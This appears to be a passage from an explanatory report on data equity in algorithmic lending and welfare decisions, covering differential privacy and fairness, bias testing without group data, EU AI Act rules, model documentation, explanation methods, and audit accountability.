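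Noise added for privacy can also make a fairness test unreliable, in addition to the sampling error that small groups already have. If a lender approves 50% of a large group and 8 of 20 people in a small one, the ratio of selection rates is 0.8, which just passes the four-fifths rule. An error of 2 in the small group's approval count would change the ratio to 0.6 or 1.0.

Privacy budgets add up, so a lender that publishes a new count from the same records every month at ε = 0.5 has used a budget of 6 after a year. The guarantee also weakens quickly when it covers several people at once. For 20 people at ε = 0.5, the factor e^ε becomes e^10, or about 22,000. Differential privacy therefore does little to stop anyone from drawing conclusions, including unflattering ones, about a group.

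### Why private training can harm small groups

A neural network learns from batches of training records. For each record, the training program calculates the change to the model that would most quickly reduce its error on that record, called the record's gradient. It then adjusts the model by the average of these gradients. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, describe how the most common private method, DP-SGD, adds two steps:

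1. It shrinks any gradient above a fixed limit, so that no record has much influence. This is called clipping.
2. It adds random noise to the gradients to hide what remains of each record's influence.

Suppose a batch has 90 records from group A and 10 from group B. The model already fits group A fairly well, so each of its records pulls one of the model's parameters down by only 0.5, for a total of 45. The model fits group B badly, so each of those records pulls the parameter up by 5, for a total of 50. Without privacy protection, the parameter rises slightly and the model's errors on group B shrink. If privacy protection limits each record's pull to 1, group B's total drops to 10 while group A's stays at 45, so the parameter falls instead. The noise added for privacy further obscures what the model could have learned from the ten records.

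Bagdasaryan and colleagues first demonstrated the problem in 2019. On tasks such as guessing gender and age from photographs and classifying the sentiment of tweets, accuracy fell more for some groups than for others. Underrepresented groups had larger gradients, which clipping affects more. Demelius and colleagues review the work that followed. Farrand and colleagues found the effect even when group sizes differed only slightly and the privacy guarantee was loose. Xu and colleagues found that a larger group can lose more accuracy than a smaller one if its data are more complex, because its gradients are then larger.

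*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) explains the same pattern mathematically for simple networks. It attributes the unequal harm to clipping, imbalanced data, and differences in how strongly each group's features stand out.

### Can better settings remove the harm?

In 2023 de Oliveira and colleagues suggested that much of the harm to fairness came from poorly chosen training settings. Earlier researchers had typically chosen settings such as the learning rate for an ordinary model and reused them for the private one. When de Oliveira and colleagues chose settings for private training, the private models were not necessarily less fair.

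Demelius and colleagues tested this on six datasets of faces, handwritten digits, incomes, employment, bar exams and rearrests. On the smaller datasets they tried 384 combinations of settings for private training. Choosing settings for the private model often gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness than reusing old ones, but it did not reliably remove the unequal harm. A variant of DP-SGD that shrinks all gradients by the same factor did not reliably remove it either, and worked well only with some settings. Trying many settings also leaks some information about the training data.

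The answer also depends on the measure. In the income data, private training widened the gap between men and women in accuracy but not in AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks positives above negatives. This may explain part of the disagreement, since de Oliveira and colleagues used AUC and most earlier researchers used accuracy.

Another option is to change the clipping. Some versions of private training adjust the clipping limit as they go, and the limit can fall so low that it suppresses most of what small groups contribute. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) sets a minimum for the limit and reports significantly better accuracy for the class on which the model had been least accurate.

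### When privacy seems to improve fairness

Nichani, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?*, argue that privacy can harm fairness, leave it unchanged or improve it, depending on the data. They prove this for a simple case in which noise goes directly into the data. Each group has as many positives as negatives, scores follow a normal distribution, and each group gets its own model. They measure how easy it is to tell a group's positives from its negatives by:

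separability = d² / (8(σ² + η²))

Here d is the distance between the average positive and the average negative, σ² is the variance within each class, and η² is the variance of the privacy noise. Their measure of unfairness is the difference in separability between the groups. The table shows the formula's results for their three examples, without noise and with η² = 1, along with the lowest error rates possible with the same data.

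| Example | Difference in separability | Error rates without noise (groups 1 and 2) | Error rates with noise (groups 1 and 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3, rising to 3.9 | 0.03%, 0.1% | 0.1%, 7.4% |
| 2 | 11.1, falling to 0.3 | 18.0%, 0.0% | 19.2%, 12.2% |
| 3 | 4.9, falling to 2.1 | 0.1%, 20.2% | 1.8%, 33.4% |

Nichani and colleagues count the first example as privacy hurting fairness and the other two as privacy helping. But noise made the predictions worse for both groups in all three. In the second example, the gap narrows because the better-served group loses most of its advantage, which is levelling down. In the third, the gap in error rates grows from about 20 percentage points to 32, but the separability measure falls because it reflects the ratio between error rates, which drops from more than 300 to about 18.

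They also report that, in the second example, simple classifiers were sometimes fairer at the same accuracy after the noise was added. This can't be an advantage of privacy itself, since anyone with the original data could add the same noise. The result refutes the idea that privacy always widens the gap between groups, but it does not show that privacy makes anyone better off.

### What is provably impossible

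The best-known impossibility result is by Cummings and colleagues (2019). According to *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens*, they showed that no ε-differentially private classifier can both satisfy equal opportunity (equal true positive rates) and be more accurate than a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same decision.

*Improving Fairness and Privacy in Selection Problems* (2020) explains the core of the proof, which goes roughly as follows for a lender:

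1. Suppose the lender's training method sometimes produces a rule that approves some applicants and refuses others.
2. Changing one record can reduce the probability of that rule by at most a factor of e^ε, so it can't fall to zero. By changing one record after another, the lender can reach any other dataset of the same size, and the probability is still above zero.
3. In at least one of those datasets, the rule has unequal true positive rates.
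4. A method that is always fair can therefore only approve everyone or refuse everyone.

The conclusion applies only to methods that must always be fair. With 2,000 records and ε = 0.5, the argument guarantees only that the unfair rule keeps at least e^−1,000 times its original probability, which is far too small to matter in practice. A private method could still be fair nearly all the time. *Fair Inputs and Fair Outputs* (2020) notes that Cummings and colleagues provided a private algorithm that is approximately fair with high probability.

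The proof also does not cover (ε, δ)-differential privacy, a slightly weaker form of privacy. It allows the probability of an answer to exceed the usual limit by a small amount δ, so some rules can have zero probability on one dataset and a positive probability on another. *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* describes two algorithms by Jagielski and colleagues that combine this form of privacy with equalized odds. DP-SGD also provides (ε, δ)-differential privacy.

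Agarwal (2020) extended the result to any distribution of the data and to true positive rates that differ by no more than a fixed limit, according to *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021). The 2021 paper also proves that for some distributions, equal opportunity alone rules out useful predictions, even without privacy. *Improving Fairness and Privacy in Selection Problems* shows, however, that privacy and perfect fairness can be compatible when a system selects people from a pool at random, with better odds for those who score higher.

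*How unfair is private learning?* (2022) proves a different limit, which applies when the data contain many rare groups. A model that is strictly private and accurate on average must then be less accurate for those groups. For example, suppose a lender protects each recorded outcome by flipping it with probability 1 / (1 + e^ε), which is 47.5% at ε = 0.1. Everyone in a group repaid, and the lender predicts whichever outcome is more common in the group's altered records. In a group of 20,000, about 10,500 records are still marked "repaid", and the prediction is almost certain to be right. In a group of 20, it is right only about 59% of the time. A lender that accepts low accuracy for everyone can still be both private and fair.

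The conflict between privacy and fairness is less serious with large datasets. Nichani and colleagues cite a proof by Mangold and colleagues (2023) that the difference in fairness between a private model and an ordinary one shrinks in inverse proportion to the amount of data, so ten times as many records would cut it to about a tenth.

### Who is most exposed

Privacy risk can be unequal. In a membership inference attack, someone with access to a model tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in its training data. Models tend to make predictions with higher confidence on records they were trained on, which the attacker can use as evidence. If a lender trained a model only on people in debt counseling, learning that Alice was in the data would reveal that she had sought counseling.

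Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, ran such attacks on models trained with six real datasets and one artificial one. The smallest groups were consistently the most exposed. Under simplifying assumptions, one record's influence on how the model treats its group is proportional to 1/n, where n is the group's size. Removing one person from a group of 20 takes away 5% of the model's data on that group, which an attacker may notice.

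Chang and Shokri found in 2021 that fairness methods could make some groups more exposed to privacy attacks. Suleymanov and colleagues did not find this to be a general rule. Reweighting the training data usually reduced the risk slightly. Repeatedly retraining under a fairness constraint gave the largest reductions for random forests but did poorly for simpler models. Adjusting predictions afterward made attacks little better than guessing but lowered accuracy, though not always for the same groups. Overall accuracy under the fairness methods usually stayed within 3 percentage points of the original, while accuracy for individual groups changed by up to 33 points.

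Differential privacy blocked most of the attacks but made the model much less accurate for some people. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each group gained or lost when a private random forest replaced an ordinary one, with no fairness method applied.

| Dataset | Disadvantaged group, unfavorable outcome | Advantaged group, unfavorable outcome | Disadvantaged group, favorable outcome | Advantaged group, favorable outcome |
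|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing (age) | +4.1 | +1.6 | −39.7 | −35.0 |
| COMPAS (race) | +12.8 | +13.9 | −29.9 | −36.7 |
| Medical spending survey (race) | +2.3 | +5.2 | −25.4 | −33.1 |

In these three datasets, the loss of accuracy depended much more on a person's outcome than on the protected attribute, although Suleymanov and colleagues emphasize the harm to underrepresented groups. Accuracy among people with a favorable outcome is the true positive rate, so the private models gave unfavorable predictions to many more people in both groups who deserved favorable ones. Most fairness measures still improved, but the researchers point out that this often happened because the model had become worse for everyone.

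Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, measure how unequally groups are exposed to privacy attacks. They define an attacker's advantage as twice the attacker's accuracy, minus 1, so random guessing scores 0, and compare the advantage for the most and least exposed groups. For a network that reads handwritten digits, with each digit as a group, the gap was 4.9 percentage points after ordinary training and 3.5 after private training. Two older audit methods gave smaller gaps, and with both, private training appeared to widen the gap slightly. The older methods apply one threshold to many records, while Yang and colleagues use a separate threshold for each record, which makes the attack stronger.

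Yang and colleagues also found that groups with larger gradients leaked more, and reduced the gap by giving each group its own clipping limit. This could create a new conflict, because clipping an exposed group more tightly protects its members but also limits what the model can learn about them.

### Testing for fairness without group data

Privacy creates a second problem for fairness before any model is built, because a lender without records of group membership can't apply the group criteria directly. The lender has several alternatives, but each introduces its own errors.

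The simplest way to learn which group people belong to is to ask them, but answers are voluntary and those who reply may not be typical. In the original lending example, the selection rates were 50% in group A and 32% in group B, a ratio of 0.64. Suppose the lender asks after making its decisions, and 80% of approved applicants reply but only 40% of refused ones. Among those who reply, the selection rates are 67% and 48%, and the ratio rises to 0.73. Asking everyone before the decision avoids this bias, but some applicants may worry that their answer will count against them.

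A lender can instead estimate group membership from names and addresses, using census figures on how common each surname is in each group and who lives in each neighborhood. If the guesses are wrong at random, the groups look more alike than they are. When a quarter of each group is misclassified, the lender's apparent selection rates are 45.5% and 36.5%. Their ratio is 0.802, so a lender that should fail the four-fifths rule passes.

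Guesses about group membership can also exaggerate a gap in lending rates. The bank that scored applicants only by zip code lent to everyone in the north of the city, and so to 80% of group A and 20% of group B. An auditor who guessed group from address, which is right 80% of the time, would count everyone from the north as group A and everyone from the south as group B, so the apparent rates would be 100% and 0%. An auditor therefore cannot tell which way a test will err from the accuracy of the guesses alone, and also needs to know whether the mistakes are related to the lender's decisions.

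Adding deliberate errors to the answers avoids this problem. The lender asks each applicant to toss two coins in private and give the wrong group if both land heads. A quarter of the answers are wrong, so no single answer proves which group an applicant belongs to, and the method satisfies differential privacy with ε of about 1.1. The lender can correct the result because it knows the error rate and the coin tosses are independent of its decisions. With two groups of equal size, it doubles the apparent gap of 9 percentage points to get the true gap of 18. Doubling the gap also doubles its margin of error, so the lender needs about four times as many applicants for the same precision.

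Encrypted computation lets organizations calculate a total without seeing the individual answers. Suppose a lender and a regulator want to count the borrowers in group B. Each borrower takes 1 for group B or 0 for group A and splits it into two random-looking numbers that add up to it, such as 731 and −730 for a 1. One number goes to the lender and the other to the regulator, and neither can tell the borrower's group from one number alone. When they each add up the numbers they received and combine their totals, they get the exact count. This adds no statistical error, although people can still give false answers. The answers stay private only if the lender and regulator don't share the individual numbers. Even then, if the count rises by one after a single new borrower joins, it reveals that the borrower is in group B. Adding noise to the total would hide this, but would make the results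 less accurate, especially for small groups.

The last option uses no group data. An auditor clusters people by their other characteristics and looks for clusters that the system treats unusually badly. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to an algorithm that gave Dutch college students risk scores from 2012 to 2023. The audit covered more than 250,000 students and found disparities between students with a non-European migration background and other students.

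Those disparities were already known, so finding them is a useful check on the method but not evidence that it would find an unknown problem. When a search covers many groups, the worst result may be due to chance, so an auditor should confirm it on new data. The method can also miss a mistreated group whose members are scattered across clusters. Holstege and colleagues describe their tool as a starting point for experts, who still have to judge whether a cluster reflects discrimination.

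### What EU law permits

European Union law gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, political opinions and health. Sex and age are not among them, so testing for differences between men and women is legally easier than testing for differences between ethnic groups.

The EU's AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the organizations that develop them or put them on the market, use special-category data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to organizations that use high-risk systems (deployers) and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model can therefore now rely on the permission too.

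The permission is for exceptional cases in which using the data is strictly necessary, and it comes with six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias.
- The organization limits reuse of the data and applies up-to-date security and privacy measures, including pseudonymization, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorized people have access, under strict and documented controls.
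- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

Some of these conditions make testing harder. The first may require an organization to explain why a search for badly treated clusters would not have been enough. The fourth appears to prevent a lender from simply handing its file to an outside auditor. The deletion rule protects applicants, but a lender that deletes the data after one correction would have to collect it again to detect a later reversal like the one in Amsterdam.

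Providers of high-risk systems have a duty, separate from Article 4a, to look for bias. This duty will apply to credit scoring from December 2027. Article 4a states that it creates no such obligation for anyone else covered by the extension, so a bank that suspects its purchased model is unfair to an ethnic minority may now investigate, but the article does not require it to.

According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities recommended in January 2026 that such processing still be allowed only when strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards. The final text keeps the strict necessity test and applies the same six conditions to everyone. A separate proposal would loosen data protection more broadly. Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that EU governments agreed on a position on October 21 that would allow more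 personal data to be used to train AI, but the proposal is not yet law.

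## Transparency: documentation and explanation

A lender with the right data can test its decisions for bias, but an applicant may not know that a model scored the application. Transparency can mean telling people that a system is in use, documenting its data and performance, or explaining its decisions. These are separate tasks, so a lender could publish its model's error rates without telling applicants why it refused them.

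### Telling people that a system is in use

Wang and colleagues cite Diakopoulos's list of five things an organization can disclose: human involvement, the data, the model, its inferences, and "algorithmic presence", meaning whether the organization uses an algorithm. Disclosing presence takes little effort, and people who don't know about an algorithm can't challenge its results. Jagadish and colleagues argue that job seekers should also learn which qualifications or characteristics a hiring tool used, and why these are relevant to the job.

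Stoyanovich and Goodman argue in *Revealing Algorithmic Rankers* (Princeton CITP, 2016) that even when a college ranking publishes every factor and weight, people may not understand why one school ranks above another. Suppose a ranking gives 90% of the weight to graduation rates and 10% to class size. If all the colleges have almost the same graduation rate, class size determines the order, although someone reading the published weights would expect it to hardly matter.

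### Datasheets, model cards and nutritional labels

Electronic components come with a datasheet that lists their characteristics and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the same for data. Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, and Stoyanovich and others have developed "nutritional labels", named after the ones on food.

| Document | What it records | Information about groups |
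|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | why and how someone made a dataset, what it contains, and its recommended uses | whether the data identify groups, for example by gender or race |
| Model card | a model's version, intended uses, training data and performance | how performance varies between demographic groups |
| Nutritional label | a short summary that helps someone judge whether data or a ranking suits their purpose | depends on the intended use |

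A datasheet can include facts that the data don't show. One datasheet question, according to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), is whether the creators got personal data from the people concerned or from third parties. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends also recording why the creators filled in missing values and what the filled-in values mean. Without that record, a lender might mistake a guess about someone's ethnicity for the person's own answer.

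*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes the nine sections in the original proposal for model cards. The "Factors" section is the most relevant to data equity because it covers differences in performance between demographic groups and between conditions such as lighting or equipment.

Developers have to write datasheets and model cards, but a program can compute a nutritional label. Jagadish and colleagues describe RankingFacts, which helps people interpret rankings, as the first prototype of an automatically computed label. Automation saves work and makes it harder to leave out an embarrassing result, but a program can't determine why someone collected the data. It also needs information about how the reader plans to use the data.

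### Do developers complete the documents?

Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, found that 43% of the models there in October 2022 (32,111 of 74,970) had model cards. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Of the cards, 74.3% had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% of models had cards and that the cards' median length was 238 words.

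Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used a program to extract standard information about 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The program found datasets listed for 39% of the models, technical limitations for 17% and an assessment of safety risks for 10%. The real figures may be higher, because the program found no statement of intended use for any model, whereas *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 18 popular model cards by hand and found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them.

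In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that 498 of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026 had a model card. Only 183 used any of the study's keywords for harmful bias, and using a keyword does not mean that the developer tested for it. Among the 500, more popular models did not have fuller documentation. Liang and colleagues did find fuller cards for the top 100 models, but they compared them with all other models that had a card.

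Even a completed evaluation section may be of little use for data equity. Liang and colleagues note that developers tend to report one result for the whole test set, which can hide poor performance for a particular group.

### Do people use them?

A researcher at Hugging Face tested whether documentation affects use by writing detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Liang and colleagues compared downloads of these models in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with downloads of 92 similar models. In one batch of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29%, with no significant change in the comparison group. In the other batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% in the comparison group.

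Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. This explanation is unconvincing because they published the two batches only a week apart and the holiday fell in both follow-up periods. Downloads also don't show whether anyone read about a model's limitations or used it more carefully. Some evidence suggests that the format matters. *MetaGAI* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Crisan and colleagues in which interactive model cards helped people understand how models behave.

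### Readable models and explanations produced afterward

Some models, such as a points system for loans, are designed so that a person can follow the calculation from the inputs to the decision. Others combine hundreds of decision trees or millions of numbers, so analysts try to explain their decisions afterward.

One way to explain a complex model is to train a simple "surrogate" model to predict its outputs, then read the surrogate. Friedler (2023) warns in a set of slides that the surrogate is not the same model. Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*, measured the difference for four models that predicted income from census data. A small decision tree matched 86% to 90% of each model's predictions. For the remaining 10% to 14% of people, the tree explains a prediction that the model did not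 make.

### Measuring the influence of one input

Another approach is to change an input and see what happens. In 2016, Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, defined the influence of input i as:

influence of i = Q(X) − Q(X₋ᵢUᵢ)

Q is the quantity the analyst wants to explain, such as the approval rate or the gap between two groups. X is the real data. X₋ᵢUᵢ is the same data after the analyst replaces each person's value for input i with one drawn at random from the whole population.

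Suppose a lender approves applicants who have a high income and live in the north of a city. Of the 1,000 applicants in group A, 750 have high incomes and 800 live in the north. Of the 1,000 in group B, 300 have high incomes and 200 live in the north. If income and address are unrelated within each group, the lender approves 600 people in group A (75% of 800) and 60 in group B (30% of 200).

Half of all applicants live in the north, so when the analyst randomizes neighborhoods, everyone has a 50% chance of a northern address. The lender would then approve half of the 300 high-income people in group B, or 150. The analyst can also randomize income, giving everyone a 52.5% chance of a high income, because 52.5% of all applicants have one.

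| What the analyst randomizes | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Gap | Influence on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 6% | 54 points | |
| Income | 42% | 10.5% | 31.5 points | 22.5 points |
| Neighborhood | 37.5% | 15% | 22.5 points | 31.5 points |
| Group membership | 60% | 6% | 54 points | 0 points |

Neighborhood influences the gap between groups more than income does. Datta and colleagues point out that an input with a high influence on such a gap is a proxy that helps cause it, while other proxies may have no effect on decisions.

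An input's influence does not measure how much the gap would shrink if the lender stopped using it. If this lender ignored neighborhoods and approved everyone with a high income, it would approve 75% of group A and 30% of group B. The gap would fall by only 9 points, to 45.

Group membership has no influence because the lender doesn't use it. *Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering* (2017) explains that the method measures explicit use of an input, not its use through related inputs. This can be helpful, as when Datta and colleagues imagine a moving company that hires more men than women. If gender has no influence and the ability to lift heavy weights has a lot, the company may have a legal defense. But a lender could also truthfully report that ethnicity had no influence while using addresses to much the same effect. To measure indirect influence, Friedler recommends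 removing a feature along with any information about it in the other features. Here, removing all information about group membership would eliminate the 54-point gap.

### When inputs act together

An analyst can explain a decision about one person by measuring the chance that randomizing an input would change it. This fails for a rejected applicant who has a low income and lives in the south, because either is enough for rejection. Changing only one input never changes the decision, so neither appears to matter. If the analyst replaces both with those of a randomly chosen applicant, the chance of approval is 33% (660 of 2,000).

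Explaining a model's predictions one input at a time often fails. Datta and colleagues examined a model's predictions for 19,537 people in census data and found that, for more than half of them, no single input had any influence on the prediction.

Their solution is the Shapley value, which economists developed to divide a group's earnings among its members. The analyst randomizes the inputs one after another, notes how much each one adds to the chance of a different decision, and averages the results over every possible order:

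Shapley value of i = average over all orders of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of inputs already randomized, and v(S) is the chance that randomizing them changes the decision. The table compares two applicants whom the lender refused.

| | Low income, south | High income, south |
|---|---|---|
| Decision changes if income is random | 0% | 0% |
| Decision changes if neighborhood is random | 0% | 50% |
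| Decision changes if both are random | 33% | 33% |
| Shapley value of income | 16.5 points | −8.5 points |
| Shapley value of neighborhood | 16.5 points | 41.5 points |

For the applicant with a high income, randomizing income first does not change the chance of approval. Randomizing it after neighborhood lowers the chance from 50% to 33%, because the applicant may lose the high income. The average of these two changes, 0 and −17 percentage points, is −8.5, which indicates that income counted in this applicant's favor.

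The Shapley value is the only method that meets three conditions: inputs with identical effects get equal values, the values add up to the joint influence, and an input that contributes more never gets a lower value. Calculating it exactly takes a lot of computation. Fifteen inputs have about 1.3 trillion possible orders, so analysts estimate the values from a random sample.

The answer also depends on the comparison. Someone who wants to know why a friend got a loan and they did not should replace their own inputs with the friend's rather than random ones. Datta and colleagues let the analyst choose the replacement values.

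### Do explainability scores measure understanding?

Munoz and colleagues propose several scores for how explainable a model is. One is the alpha score, the share of features needed to reach, for example, 90% of total importance. If four features have importances of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, the top three are needed to reach 90%, so the score is 0.75. A lower score is supposed to mean the model is easier to explain.

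Importance spread measures how far the importances p are from a uniform distribution u, in which every feature matters equally:

spread = ½ Σ pⱼ log₂(pⱼ/mⱼ) + ½ Σ uⱼ log₂(uⱼ/mⱼ), where mⱼ = (pⱼ + uⱼ)/2

It is 0 if all features are equally important and approaches 1 if one of many features dominates. A third score, the fluctuation ratio, measures how often the average prediction switches between rising and falling as a feature increases. These are the results for three of the models trained on census data:

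| Model | Alpha score (lower is better) | Spread (higher is better) | Fluctuation ratio (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.125 | 0.697 | 0.000 |
| XGBoost | 0.083 | 0.755 | 0.206 |
| Neural network | 0.208 | 0.630 | 0.029 |

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so a person could check a prediction by hand. XGBoost combines many decision trees, which makes its predictions harder to check. Yet XGBoost does better on the first two scores, because they measure how concentrated feature importance is rather than how hard the calculation is to follow.

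Adding unused features can even improve the alpha score. A model that uses income alone scores 1, the worst possible result, because it needs 100% of its features. If the developer adds 99 unused columns, the score improves to 0.01, although the model is no easier to understand.

All of these scores are computed without asking people anything. Munoz and colleagues cite other researchers who measured how quickly and accurately people complete tasks with the help of an explanation. A lender could give applicants an explanation and test whether they can predict which changes would get them a loan. This would take longer than computing a score, but it would measure how well applicants understand the explanation.

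### Conflicts with fairness and privacy

An explanation can be accurate on average but much less accurate for a minority group. Suppose a surrogate matches 90% of the lender's decisions for group A, which makes up 90% of applicants, but only 70% for group B. Overall it matches 88%, about as well as the surrogates Munoz and colleagues tested. But 30% of group B would get reasons for a decision the lender did not make.

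Munoz and colleagues compared people with different predictions, not protected groups. For XGBoost, the overall list of most important features overlapped with the lists for each prediction by an average of only 0.32, where 1 means identical lists. The overall list may therefore be a bad guide for people a lender refuses.

Explanations can also reveal information about other people. If a lender tells an applicant, "You resemble this earlier borrower, who defaulted", the lender may expose that borrower's record. Even a report on the influence of each input can leak information, because the analyst calculates that influence from people's data. Datta and colleagues protect such reports with differential privacy and conclude that the reports need very little added noise.

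This is true for large groups, but for small ones the noise causes the same problem as in published counts. At ε = 0.5, the noise changes the reported gap between two groups by an average of 10 percentage points if the smaller group has 20 people.

A company can also make an unfair model look fair by choosing an explanation that leaves out the inputs responsible for the unfairness.

### Readable but unfair, opaque but fair on a test

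The rule that approves people with high incomes in the north is completely transparent because anyone can read it, but it refuses 80% of high-income people in group B and only 20% of those in group A. If people with the same income are equally likely to repay wherever they live, the lender has no good reason for this difference. Amsterdam's welfare model was also readable, and it still wrongly flagged some groups more often than others.

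An opaque model can pass a fairness test because the group criteria require only the model's scores or decisions, the outcomes, and group membership. The random forest trained on newer census data, for example, was close to calibrated for men and women, although its many trees are hard to follow. An auditor could detect the northern lender's disparity without seeing its rule, but would need the rule, or a faithful explanation of it, to learn that addresses were part of the cause.

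## Accountability: audits, responsibility and law

In 2007, Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, defined accountability as a relationship in which one party must explain and justify its conduct to another, which can ask questions, pass judgment and sometimes impose consequences. An auditor may find that a lender wrongly refuses people in one group, but that finding alone does not make anyone answer for it. Calling a lender "accountable" therefore means little until someone specifies who must answer, to whom, for what, and what happens if the answer is inadequate.

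If one part of accountability is missing, the rest can be ineffective. In Amsterdam, the council of benefit recipients questioned the city about its welfare model and opposed the project, but the city could go ahead anyway.

### The problem of many hands

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum explained why it is often hard to find the person who should answer for a computer system. One reason is the problem of many hands: when many people build and run a system, no single contribution seems large enough to deserve the blame. She also pointed to the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies' practice of claiming ownership of software while denying liability for it.

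In the case of the lender that recorded 50 good customers in group B as defaulters, suppose a contractor posted the customers' payments late, an analyst turned the records into labels, an outside company trained the model, a manager set the threshold and a loan officer sent the refusals. Each could truthfully say that they did their job and never meant to harm anyone.

Nissenbaum argued that several people can each be fully accountable for the same harm, so blame does not shrink as more people share the work. One proposed remedy was strict liability, under which a software producer pays for the harm a defect causes even if nobody can prove carelessness. This would give companies a reason to look for faults early. It would also make them pay for some faults they could not reasonably have found, and they would probably pass that cost on to customers.

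### What the indicators miss

Accountability has no accepted metric, partly because it is not a property of a model. Two banks could use the same model and make the same decisions, but only one might have a manager who must reverse wrongful refusals. Any formula that uses only scores, outcomes and groups would give both banks the same rating.

The usual indicators instead measure the organization, such as how quickly it responds to incidents. Suppose a lender resolves ten complaints in two days each and takes 200 days to correct its late-payment records. Its average response time is 20 days, but drops to two if it files the records problem under "maintenance". The average also leaves out unreported harm, and the 50 refused customers may never learn why the lender turned them down.

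Another indicator is the share of required audits that an organization completes. A lender that declares two scoring tools and audits both has a completion rate of 100%, even if it uses eight others. The completed audits may also be useless, since the lender with late-posted payments would pass any test that compared its decisions with its own labels.

The share of harmed people who got a remedy would be more informative. If five of the 50 customers complained and received loans, the share is 10%, however fast the lender acted. But nobody can calculate this share without finding the other 45.

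### The choices in an audit

An audit begins with a criterion, and whoever chooses it may determine the result. At a threshold of 0.4, the lender in the running example would pass an audit for equalized odds and fail one for demographic parity. Amsterdam chose the share of each group that its model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports explains that the city rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure focused too narrowly on efficiency. Its argument was reasonable, but the city was choosing the test for its own model.

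Someone also has to choose which groups to compare. The city adjusted its model only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports asked for results on eight characteristics: gender, three age cutoffs, Dutch citizenship, Western citizenship, and full-time and part-time parenthood. These results showed that full-time parents had fared worse after the adjustment.

An audit's findings depend just as much on the choice of data. Lighthouse Reports obtained results for the training and test data, the first trial and the live pilot. An auditor with results from only the first trial would have concluded that the adjustment had worked and missed the reversal in the pilot.

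What an auditor can discover depends on access, which varied widely among the audits described earlier:

| What the auditors could use | Example | What they could not see |
|---|---|---|
| The system's answers to their own inputs | Buolamwini and Gebru's test of face programs | how the programs worked, or how they performed on customers' photographs |
| Scores and later outcomes | ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS | how the model calculated the scores |
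| Scores, health records and costs | Obermeyer and colleagues' hospital study | whether other hospitals had the same problem |
| Code and totals for each group | Lighthouse Reports' analysis in Amsterdam | individual applicants' records |

Lastly, someone has to decide what happens if the system fails. The organization might have to repair it, stop using it, compensate people or pay a fine. After many audits, the organization doesn't have to do anything. Amsterdam chose to end its pilot, and the maker of the health care algorithm chose to work with the researchers who had criticized it.

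### First-party, contracted and independent audits

In a first-party audit, an organization tests its own system. It has full access and can fix problems before they harm anyone, but it can also choose an easy test or skip the audit. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. The self-auditing process that Wang and colleagues propose for public health researchers is also a first-party audit. It could help a conscientious team find its mistakes, but outsiders would have to take the team's word for the result.

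In a contracted audit, an organization pays another company to test its system. The auditor can see confidential data and has no part in building the system. However, the organization usually sets the scope, may control the report, and decides whether to hire the same auditor again.

Independent auditors, such as journalists and academics, choose their own questions and publish what they find, but they usually have the least access. Independent and first-party audits can work well together. In the health care case, outside researchers devised the test, and the manufacturer repeated it on patient records that the researchers did not have.

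### How outsiders tested Amsterdam's data

European data protection law prevented Amsterdam from giving Lighthouse Reports the applicants' records, so the journalists designed the tests, and the city ran them on the real data and returned confusion matrices for each group. The analysis took eight months. Lighthouse Reports suggests that similar arrangements could become a template for auditing public algorithms.

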